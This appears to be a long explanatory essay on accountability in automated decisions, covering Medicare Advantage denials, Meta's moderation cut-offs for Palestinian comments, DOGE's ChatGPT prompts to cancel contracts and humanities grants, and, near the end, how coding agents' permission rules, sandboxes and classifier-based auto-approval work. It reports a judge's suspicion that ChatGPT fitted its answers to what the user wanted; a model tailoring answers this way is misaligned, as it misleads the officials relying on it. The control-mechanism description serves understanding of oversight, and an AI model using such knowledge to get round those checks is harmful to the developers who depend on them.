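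In October 2024 a Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) had risen from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, cite the increase as evidence against nH Predict, which UnitedHealth began using in July 2019. The timing is consistent with this, but nH Predict may not have been the main cause. Post-acute care includes rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict, and the Senate report also discussed other software. naviHealth's restrictions on admissions could also have raised the refusal rate.

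Riebel and colleagues represent the patients and families in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

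UnitedHealth argued that its case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because only doctors refuse care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument in its March *Order* (2026). It required the company to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers, along with documents on the tool's design and the company's internal AI Review Board. The records could show how much the target influenced recommendations across a staff of 2,000, which the accounts of a few former employees cannot establish.

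A later *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action. The two sides were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, or whether nH Predict had replaced doctors' decisions.

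Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances, not on software that ignores them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told STAT that insurers may use a program to predict a stay but may not end care because of the prediction alone. A clinician must first reassess the patient. The rule would bar an insurer from stopping payment on day 17 just because a program had predicted 16.6 days. A staff target is harder to challenge under the rule, because the target limits the total for a group of patients without setting the outcome for any one patient. The IDF's procedure in Gaza had a similar gap, since it required approval for each strike but not for the number of people being tracked.

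### Medicare's WISeR trial

Yaver (2026) points out in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that traditional Medicare has rarely required advance approval for treatment. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private contractors use AI to help review requests for procedures that often bring patients little benefit, such as steroid injections, nerve stimulation and back surgery.

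The trial has reduced the number of these procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six trial states with others over the first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the trial. The study counted procedures, so it cannot show how many of the patients who went without them would have benefited.

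Federal officials say advance approval helps to reduce fraud and control costs, while doctors and patients described Medicare's trial of AI for such approvals as "horrendous" to Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the government's records. The foundation's Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that they show widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate voted along party lines in July to reject a Democratic attempt to end the trial.

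Contractors can earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal, and a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. Between January and March, the agency wrote to four of the six contractors about problems including backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusals.

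The financial penalty works only if patients appeal. If they appealed and won as often as Medicare Advantage members did in 2023, a contractor would lose its payment for about one refusal in ten and keep it for the rest, including any mistaken refusals that nobody challenged.

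## Removal cut-offs and reviewer scores at Meta

Published testimony does not establish who lowered Lavender's cut-off, or by how much. The figures are public for a change at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its software had needed to be 80% certain that a comment was hostile before hiding it, and in October 2023 Meta lowered that to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. In January 2025 its leaders announced a general increase in the certainty required. Meta also pays outside firms for reviewers who judge posts one at a time, and their work is measured far more closely.

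### From a score to a hidden post

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes two kinds of software. A classifier, a program trained to recognise a type of content, predicts whether a post breaks a particular rule, such as the one against hate speech. A separate system uses the prediction to decide whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people (known as demotion) or send it to a human reviewer. In simplified form, a post can go three ways:

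- If it scores above a high cut-off, the software removes or hides it without asking anyone.
- If it scores between that cut-off and a lower one, it joins a queue for a reviewer.
- If it scores below both, it stays up unless a user reports it, and software may handle the report too.

Meta ranks the queue so that reviewers see the most harmful posts first. Previously, they spent too much time on posts that were mild or broke no rule. When Meta lowers the upper of the two cut-offs, software removes some posts that a reviewer would otherwise have read. This helps shorten the queue when it is too long, but it is risky if the classifier is poor.

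A user who disagrees with a decision can appeal to Meta and then to the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. Software can also decide the appeal to Meta. In the Board's *Multiple Case Decision*, users had asked Meta to take down three posts about the war in Gaza, and an automated tool led to all three appeals being closed without human review.

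### From 80% to 25%

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the October change on 21 October 2023, two weeks after the Hamas-led attack on Israel. Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated its figures in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that December. Meta normally hid an Instagram comment when its software was at least 80% certain that the comment was hostile. After the attack it halved that figure across part of the Middle East, and soon afterwards lowered it again for the Palestinian territories alone. Shtaya (2023), in *How Meta’s platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*, lists the places affected:

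| Origin of the comment | Usual cut-off | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian territories | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt | 80% | 40% | 40% |

After the second change, if one person in Egypt and another in the West Bank posted the same comment and both comments scored 30%, Meta would hide only the one from the West Bank. If the scores were accurate, 60% to 75% of the comments that Meta began hiding when it lowered the cut-off from 40% to 25% broke no rule.

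Hiding a comment is milder than deleting it. According to The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023), hidden comments moved to the bottom of the list, where readers had to click to see them. A Meta spokesperson told the site that the company hid the flag in certain "offensive" contexts and had made no new rule about it. But the comment contained only three flags. Nobody has published its score, so it is unclear whether the lower cut-off was the reason it was hidden.

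### An engineer's objection

No published account names the people who proposed or approved the change. The best evidence of their rank comes from the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, a December 2024 investigation based on leaked messages and interviews with five current and former employees. One of them said that Meta had changed Instagram's code within a week of the attack, making it "more aggressive towards Palestinian people". In the messages, an engineer warned that the order might bias the system against Palestinian users. Meta acknowledged making the change.

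An engineer who objects to an order is in nearly the opposite position to the Israeli officer who added 1,200 names on his own initiative. The engineer may have been able to change the input, but someone else apparently decided to change it.

Meta's own explanation also suggests that responsibility lay above the engineer. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, summarising the *Journal*'s report, says the 40% cut-off worked in Israel and the neighbouring countries, while violent content kept coming from the Palestinian areas. A spokesperson said that Palestinian comments broke the rules more often, and that Meta had lowered the cut-off there to match the results elsewhere. On this account, somebody chose the goal of equal results in every region, and the 25% cut-off followed from it. The engineer would have had as little freedom as a fraud analyst whose manager asks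 for exactly 35,600 names. Whoever adopted the goal made the weighty decision, perhaps without asking how many harmless comments would disappear.

Staff who disagreed had little influence. One wrote in an internal forum that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment". According to a letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2024), Meta began investigating an employee in January 2024 who had circulated a letter demanding openness about the censorship of Palestinian content. The investigation is unlikely to have encouraged others to speak up.

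It is also unclear how long the lower cut-off lasted. Meta told the BBC that it had reversed the measures it introduced at the start of the war, but gave no date, so Palestinians may have been subject to the 25% cut-off for up to 14 months. In March 2024, the senators had asked for a list of every country or territory where Meta had changed a cut-off in the previous five years, with dates, reasons and levels. In an earlier reply to Warren, the company had admitted lowering the confidence level at which it acted automatically, but had not mentioned that the level was lower for Palestinians.

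The Oversight Board separately recommended that Meta explain how it sets its cut-offs. In a report on the second half of 2024, Meta marked the recommendation as complete and cited several general pages on enforcement. The only thresholds it mentioned in that reply were for account penalties such as suspension, not the cut-offs the Board had asked about.

### Arguments over the lower cut-off

Meta had a real emergency. Ynetnews reports that comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories increased five- to tenfold, and that Hamas supporters were posting comments mocking Israelis who had been killed or kidnapped. The company had used similar temporary measures in earlier wars and during the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Reviewers could not have read every comment in time, and threats do less harm when they are hidden.

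Meta's published figures are weaker evidence of the surge than they look. UPI (2023) reported that Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items in the first three days, and according to the senators' letter it did so for 2.2 million in Hebrew and Arabic in the first nine. A lower cut-off raises such totals even if posts are no worse than before, and the totals include mistaken removals.

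Both sides can cite the classifiers' weaknesses. In 2022 the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which Meta had hired to audit its conduct during the fighting of May 2021, found that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. A lower cut-off helps if the software tends to score hostile Palestinian comments too low, but makes matters worse if it tends to score harmless ones too high. The auditors also found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, which suggests that the scores were too high. But those removals covered all sorts of posts, so they do not show how the comment filter performed two years later.

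The case for Meta is weakest on Hebrew. Shtaya writes that by September 2023 the company had reported that its classifier for hostile Hebrew speech was working. A few weeks later it admitted internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments, for lack of data. A cut-off has no effect on comments that are never scored, so the gap between Israelis writing in Hebrew and Palestinians writing in Arabic was probably wider than the cut-offs of 40% and 25% suggest. This is hard to reconcile with the report that the 40% cut-off worked in Israel, unless the improvement came from comments in other languages or from other filters.

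Meta has since assigned more people to the problem. It says it increased its resources for moderating Hebrew after the attack (Meta, 2024) and, in November 2024, began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect (Meta, 2025). These steps should reduce mistakes on posts that people review, but they help much less with comments that software hides without human review.

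### Complaints and a failed appeal

Human Rights Watch's *Meta’s Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 cases in which platforms, mainly Facebook and Instagram, suppressed peaceful posts about Israel and Palestine in October and November 2023. All but one supported the Palestinians. Human Rights Watch had asked the public for examples of any viewpoint, and it warns that the cases may not reflect the overall pattern. Most were in English, and they came from more than 60 countries, so a cut-off for comments from the Palestinian territories cannot explain most of them. Human Rights Watch also blamed Meta's broad ban on praising "dangerous organisations", its uneven use of exceptions for newsworthy posts, and its apparent deference to government requests. Kishtwari (2026), in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, describes a study of more recent complaints that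 has the same limitation, as it uses 3,520 cases that people had submitted to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group.

The BBC used comparison groups, which makes its evidence stronger. In the year after the attack, engagement (comments, reactions and shares) fell by 77% on the Facebook pages of 20 Palestinian news organisations. It rose by 37% on 20 Israeli pages and by nearly 100% on 30 Arabic-language pages based elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in Arabic news does not explain the fall. However, the study did not cover Instagram's comment filter, and Meta had made several changes at once, including new limits on who could comment. Meta said that pages posting only about the war were more likely to be affected, and denied deliberately suppressing any particular voice.

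In more than 300 of Human Rights Watch's cases, users could not appeal because the mechanism did not work. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* describes a case in which it did. In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Software removed it for breaking the rule on graphic content. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal because the classifier had "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rule. The appeal therefore relied on the same kind of evidence as the removal. Meta reversed the decision only after the Board chose the case. It decided that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which the rule required for removal, and restored the post behind a warning screen.

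Meta had also lowered the cut-off for this classifier, for posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, and had not restored it by 11 December. The Oversight Board thought this might have made the problem worse. The effect on this post is uncertain, because the software rated it with high confidence and might well have removed it under the old cut-off too. The appeals process failed more clearly, because no person read the appeal. The Board accepted that a company may restrict more speech for a short time in a crisis, but not at the expense of posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. Meta had tried to limit the damage by not applying the usual account penalties to people whose videos it removed for matching a banned one.

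### The reversal in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta would require much more certainty before removing a post. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, explained why in a statement called *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. Meta had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and he thought one or two of every ten removals might have been wrong. From then on, software would search mainly for serious violations such as terrorism, child abuse and fraud, and Meta would generally wait for somebody to report milder ones. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would "catch less bad stuff".

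This time the leaders changed the cut-offs openly and took responsibility for the change. They still didn't publish the old or new figures, so outsiders could learn the direction of the change but not its size. Two months earlier, Meta had assured a group of senators that its automated systems found and removed violating posts and that AI had greatly improved, according to a later letter by Luján, Rosen and Heinrich (2025). The three senators asked what share of the posts that Meta would previously have removed but now leaves up were aimed at Jewish people.

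The evidence on the change's effects is incomplete. Meta said in May 2025 that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and harassment had risen slightly. In *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub*, ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, blames the January policies for a dramatic increase in antisemitism and extremism on the company's platforms. But Meta loosened its written rules on hateful speech at the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed to the cut-offs alone.

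### How auditors score reviewers

The contracted reviewers have no say over these numbers. A reviewer opens the next post in the queue, compares it with the rules and chooses an action. An auditor later judges a sample of the same posts, and the share on which the two agree is the reviewer's accuracy score. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported in The Verge that the target was 95% at a site in Phoenix, Arizona, and that reviewers had good reason to dispute every decision an auditor marked as wrong. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says an outside advisory group concluded that the auditing method was well designed, if Facebook carried it out as described.

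A high score shows that a reviewer applies the rules as the auditor does, which is useful when thousands of people have to be consistent, but the outcome can still be wrong. The rule in the Al-Shifa case banned any video of visible internal organs outside a medical setting, although the stated purpose of the policy was to let people condemn atrocities. The Board noted that Meta tells reviewers to follow the letter of such bans. A reviewer who left up such a video because it exposed a possible war crime would have served the policy's purpose but presumably received a lower score.

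A single percentage also doesn't show which kind of mistake a reviewer makes. Suppose an auditor checks each reviewer's decisions on 100 posts, ten of which broke the rules. One reviewer is too lenient and leaves up five of the ten, but makes no other mistakes. Another is too strict and removes all ten along with five harmless posts. Both score 95%. A reviewer who left up all 100 posts without reading them would score 90%.

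A contractor can also press reviewers to work quickly by setting an average handling time, even though Facebook said in 2018 that they did not have to get through a set number of posts. If the expected average is 60 seconds, a reviewer who spends five minutes on a doubtful post has to make up four minutes elsewhere, which takes 24 easy posts at 50 seconds each. The reviewer can avoid this by guessing what the auditor would say.

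Meta gives reviewers tools that speed up their work, including one that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, according to Meta's *Training review teams*. The highlighting helps reviewers find violations in long posts. It could also lead a hurried reviewer to remove a news report because the word "Hamas" is highlighted, which would be a mild form of automation bias.

Reviewers therefore have discretion over doubtful posts, and they are scored individually for accuracy. The staff who set cut-offs make far more decisions at once. Suppose people in a region post ten million comments a day and 1% of them score between 25% and 40%. Lowering the cut-off from 40% to 25% would hide another 100,000 comments a day. A reviewer who spent a minute on each comment would need 208 eight-hour shifts to make that many decisions. Meta may well test such changes internally, but it publishes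 no accuracy score for them, and the public learned of the October 2023 change from a newspaper.

### Fewer reviewers and partial error rates

Meta said on 19 March 2026 that it would move enforcement work from outside firms to its own AI systems over the next few years, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams*. Some people will still review content. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says expert teams will set the policies, train the models, check their performance and make high-risk decisions, such as the final ruling when someone appeals against losing an account.

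This is the move from front-line staff to system designers that Bovens and Zouridis described in Dutch agencies. Fewer people will have to watch violent videos all day, and automated decisions aren't affected by a reviewer's need to keep handling time down. But a model can repeat one mistake in every similar post, whereas other reviewers may correctly judge a phrase that a colleague misunderstands. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that automation amplifies human error in this way, and says that machines already make most moderation decisions.

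The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some means of checking automated moderation by requiring large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate it is and how often it may be wrong. It also forbids platforms to decide users' complaints by automated means alone, which would rule out the kind of appeal that failed in the Al-Shifa case. Meta told Human Rights Watch in 2023 that people outside the EU could not appeal against demotion.

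Error rates based on reversed decisions, like appeal figures in Medicare Advantage, miss mistakes that nobody challenges. A user who does not know that Instagram has hidden a comment will not complain about it. The Oversight Board had asked Meta to publish, for each rule, the number of automated removals and the share that people later reversed. At the end of 2024 the company was still working on this and preparing accuracy figures to give the Board in confidence. The European act requires platforms to break down their accuracy figures only by the EU's official languages, which include neither Arabic nor Hebrew.

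## Cancelling US grants and contracts by prompt

In spring 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk ran for President Trump, used prompts to pick out government contracts and grants to cancel. A prompt is a question or instruction that a user types in ordinary English into a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT. Staff at Meta adjusted a cut-off on software that others had trained to recognise hostile comments, but a general-purpose model needs no special training for each task. The wording of the prompt determines both what the model looks for and how strong a connection counts as a match.

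On 26 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days and, where the law allowed, to end or change them to save money or advance his policies.

### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for veterans, had 76,000 contracts by its own count. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, started working there for DOGE on 17 March. The next day, he finished the first version of a script to sort the contracts, which he wrote with the help of AI. He told ProPublica, which published an investigation in June 2025, that nobody could have reviewed that many contracts by hand in 30 days.

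The script processed each contract in two passes:

1. It sent the first 10,000 characters, or the opening few pages, to an older OpenAI model and asked for basic facts such as the supplier and the total value.
2. It sent the same pages again and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could do without.

On its first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in public databases. Lavingia said that VA staff later fixed these errors, and that he had to use an old model because the VA already had a contract for it.

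In a separate analysis of the prompt, ProPublica found that two lines mattered most in the second pass. One marked a contract as munchable if it was "Multiple layers removed from veterans care", according to the text reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The other did the same for contracts for services that VA employees could easily take over. Lavingia did not explain how to count layers or judge what employees could easily do. He also did not define "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultants" or "diversity, equity, and inclusion".

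The model flagged several internet contracts because a hospital's internet connection is several layers away from a nurse at a bedside. That was a fairly sensible way to follow the instruction, but a hospital can't work without the internet. Other instructions conflicted with each other. Lavingia told the model to spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment but to flag "healthcare technology management", which can include the same work.

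He also gave no rule for contracts the model could not classify. One contract paid for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model found none of the basic facts it was supposed to extract, and labelled the contract munchable for lack of evidence that it supported clinical care. Whether to keep or cancel a contract when evidence is missing is a policy choice, but apparently nobody made it deliberately.

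A later part of the prompt corrected past mistakes, but every correction was an instruction to flag more contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". The list of corrections starts at number 2, and he guessed that he had disagreed with the first one and left it out. If so, he was under pressure to flag more contracts but could refuse some of the changes. Correcting a script only for the contracts it misses has much the same effect as lowering its cut-off, since nobody removes the ones it flags by mistake.

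### How many contracts the VA cancelled

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen of these to the script's list. So the VA had cancelled between 1% and 30% of the flagged contracts. One of the cancelled contracts on the list was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, and another was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The VA said it was reviewing all 76,000 contracts, but did not say how many it had finished.

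Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed these decisions several times. At least 70% of the flagged contracts were still in place in June, which fits this account, although some may have been awaiting cancellation.

Other evidence casts doubt on the quality of the review. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. An internal email sent before Lavingia's analysis limited the case for keeping a contract to 255 characters, barely enough to explain what a ceiling lift is for and who would get hurt without one. Nobody has shown that this limit applied to his list. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's stonewalling gave no confidence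 that it had done the necessary work. ProPublica also reported that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

### One question about 1,162 grants

Much more is known about how DOGE cancelled grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, because scholars and writers sued and obtained emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The endowment is a federal agency that pays for historical research, archives, museums and similar work.

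In January 2025 Trump had ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and what he called "gender ideology". DEI refers to efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. The endowment's staff reviewed every grant awarded since January 2021 and rated each one "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for how far it promoted these ideas.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the endowment's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties and neither had worked in government before, according to the judge's ruling (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

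Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each of the 1,162 grants that staff had marked "N/A", with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. The figure of 1,162 comes from the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing by the groups that sued. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term.

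ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, because sharing cultural heritage "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion". It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for an edition of ancient Roman laws. In another case, DOGE cancelled a grant for a museum's heating and cooling system after ChatGPT flagged it (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*).

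Fox also counted as DEI every grant that the endowment's staff had rated high, medium or low. Adding these to the grants ChatGPT had flagged produced a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. Neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged about 400 others. If those 400 were the only "N/A" grants that ChatGPT had not flagged, it had answered yes for roughly 760 of the 1,162 grants that staff had cleared, or two in three.

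The test had become looser at each step. Trump's order asked agencies to list organisations that had received money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes, and the endowment's staff looked for grants that promoted DEI. Fox asked whether a grant related to DEI "at all".

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and fitted its reasons to that. This is possible, but the prompt's wording alone could explain most of the answers, because nearly every humanities project has some connection to a group of people or to sharing culture more widely.

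### The same grant under two wordings

Suppose a county museum has a grant with this summary: "The museum will replace the heating and cooling system in its archive to protect 4,000 photographs of farm life. The photographs include portraits of Black and immigrant families. A free exhibition will welcome all residents."

An official could reasonably ask either of two questions about it:

- **Does this project relate at all to DEI?** Yes. One connection is enough, and the summary offers two, the portraits and the exhibition that welcomes everyone.
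- **Is the main purpose of this project to provide or advance a DEI programme?** No. The money pays for machinery that protects photographs, and the museum would need it whoever was in them.

Both answers are correct, so a better model would not remove the disagreement. Testing the model for mistakes wouldn't reveal it either.

The effect grows with the number of grants. If 50 out of 1,000 grants existed mainly to advance DEI and another 600 touched on it in some way, a model that made no mistakes would flag 650 under the first wording and 50 under the second. Whether the other 600 were flagged would depend only on the wording.

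This makes a prompt harder to check than a cut-off. When the benefits analyst lowered the cut-off, the meaning of fraud stayed the same, so an investigator could still count the innocent people on the longer list. A new prompt can change what counts as a hit. No error rate can then show which wording was right, so somebody has to decide what the policy is meant to cover.

### Who approved the cancellations

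The formal approval and the actual checking looked like this in the two agencies:

| | VA contracts | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the prompt | Lavingia, with input from DOGE colleagues | Fox |
| What the model read | First 10,000 characters of each contract | A short description of each grant |
| Who had to approve | Contracting experts and senior staff, according to the VA | The endowment's acting chairman |
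| What reviewers examined | Not published | DOGE staff read short descriptions; the chairman received a spreadsheet with brief reasons |
| Who issued the cancellation | The VA | Fox, in the chairman's name |

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not read any grant applications or project websites. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the spreadsheet, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons in it. When lawyers later showed him some of the reasons, he agreed that they made no sense.

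McDonald objected on 1 April, writing to Fox that the grants his staff had marked "N/A" were harmless, and that DOGE should not cancel a project if the stated reason showed no connection to DEI. But he added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox, who had been in government for less than a month, typed McDonald's signature on the notices, with McDonald's permission to use his name. He sent them to more than 1,400 grant holders from an email account outside the agency's usual system.

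This reverses the usual moral crumple zone, because the head of the agency bore formal responsibility for decisions that two inexperienced newcomers made. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider" but could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others.

### The court rulings

In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) temporarily suspended the mass cancellation. The court did not yet know about the use of ChatGPT, because the government had handed over only 27 documents. The government later had to produce about 3,700 more.

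In her final ruling on 7 May 2026, McMahon found that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to decide on the endowment's grants. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to withdraw the notices, but did not order immediate payment. The endowment has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

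McMahon rejected the government's argument that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox had called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. He also defended some of the answers, testifying that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, was DEI because it focused on a specific race.

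### Whether leaders chose the definition

Lavingia's defence is that "humans are the ones terminating the contracts", and he and Fox could add that the president had set the aim. Trump did want agencies to end DEI grants and cut spending, but no published evidence shows that Trump, Musk or any agency head chose the phrases "multiple layers removed" or "relate at all". Musk let Lavingia publish his code, which suggests that Musk approved of the project, but not that he had considered how the prompt would treat a ceiling lift.

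The defence is stronger at the VA, where the staff who received the list could reject its suggestions and apparently had not acted on most of them by June. At the endowment, the only senior official known to have objected to individual labels was overruled.

The endowment's case also fits the three steps of the downward path. ChatGPT made it easy to label another grant, and Cavanaugh reported the savings every week to Steve Davis, who was in effect his manager, and to other DOGE leaders. Fox controlled the wording and made it very broad. He also told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

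Fox operated ChatGPT, but by writing the one-sentence question he also did the work that Bovens and Zouridis expected of system designers. That work took specialists in the Dutch agencies years.

Although 1,057 grants were labelled DEI, his wording may have caused fewer cancellations than that. DOGE also cancelled most of the 400 or so grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, because it presumed that money awarded under President Biden was wasteful. It kept only about 40 grants in all. A grant labelled DEI could not be kept, but even without the label its chance was only roughly one in ten. A narrower question would therefore have changed the stated reason for hundreds of cancellations but probably prevented only dozens.

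The presumption against Biden-era grants mattered more than the prompt, but it is less clear who chose the presumption. McDonald understood the goal as a "clean slate". Trump's February order was broad enough to allow that goal but did not require it. Cavanaugh testified that he worked out his responsibilities partly from Davis's directions and partly from his own intuition. Nothing published suggests that anyone had to approve either prompt before its author ran it.

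## Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI models that write and run software on a developer's computer. At first, a person approved most of their actions one by one, which was far more checking than the DOGE prompts received. During 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes Codex, began moving many of these approvals to a second AI model after finding that developers were tired of approval requests and were changing their settings to avoid them.

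### The loop and its rules

A language model only produces text. To change a file or run a program it needs an *agent scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and decides when to ask a person. The model and the scaffold work in a loop:

1. The developer sets a task, such as fixing a failing test.
2. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file, editing a line or running a command.
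3. The scaffold compares the action with its rules, which may allow it, forbid it or require approval.
4. If the action needs approval, a person or a classifier allows or refuses it.
5. The scaffold runs the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one.

The question a person answers in step 4 is an *approval prompt*. (Fox's prompt, by contrast, was an instruction to the model.) In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code needs approval to run a project's tests. The screen shows the command, `npm test`, and offers four answers: yes; yes, without asking again about commands that begin this way; yes, with a switch to automatic approval; and no.

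The first answer to the approval prompt lets the agent run one command, while the second saves a rule for every future session on that project. A developer who only wants to get on with a job can therefore set a lasting policy with one keypress.

Four parties can set the rules in step 3:

- The vendor writes the defaults and decides which modes exist.
- A company administrator can send settings to every developer's machine.
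- A project's owner can store rules alongside its code, so that everyone working on it shares them. In Claude Code, a shared rule that allows an action takes effect only after the developer has agreed to trust the folder.
- The individual developer has a personal settings file and can switch modes in the middle of a session.

In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action generally overrides any rule that allows it, no matter who wrote them. Any of the four parties who write rules can therefore add restrictions, but a developer can allow an action only if none of the others has forbidden it.

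### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

The two products offer similar choices under different names, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's equivalent page, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"):

| Approach | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about most actions | Manual mode | Read-only sandbox |
| Allow listed actions | Allow rules; a "don't ask" mode refuses whatever else would need approval | Command rules |
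| Confine the agent to a sandbox | Optional, for commands | Standard; Codex asks before going outside |
| Let a second model decide | Auto mode, now the default | Auto-review, optional |
| Ask nothing | Bypass permissions | Full access |

A *sandbox*, enforced by the operating system, limits which files and networks a program can reach. In its usual mode, Codex can edit files and run routine commands in the project folder without asking, but it must ask before using the internet or changing anything outside the folder. Claude Code asks more often in Manual mode because its approval rules depend mainly on the kind of action, and most edits and commands need approval wherever they take place.

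Codex used to have a stricter policy, "untrusted", which required approval for any command not known to be safe, even inside the sandbox (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). OpenAI retired the policy on 20 August 2026 (*Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*), which changed how much its customers' developers would see. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) warns that teams that relied on the policy as a human checkpoint now have to write their own rules.

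Claude Code's auto mode applies the written rules first. It then lets the agent read files and edit most of those in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. By default the classifier blocks actions such as:

- releasing software to live systems
- deleting cloud storage in bulk
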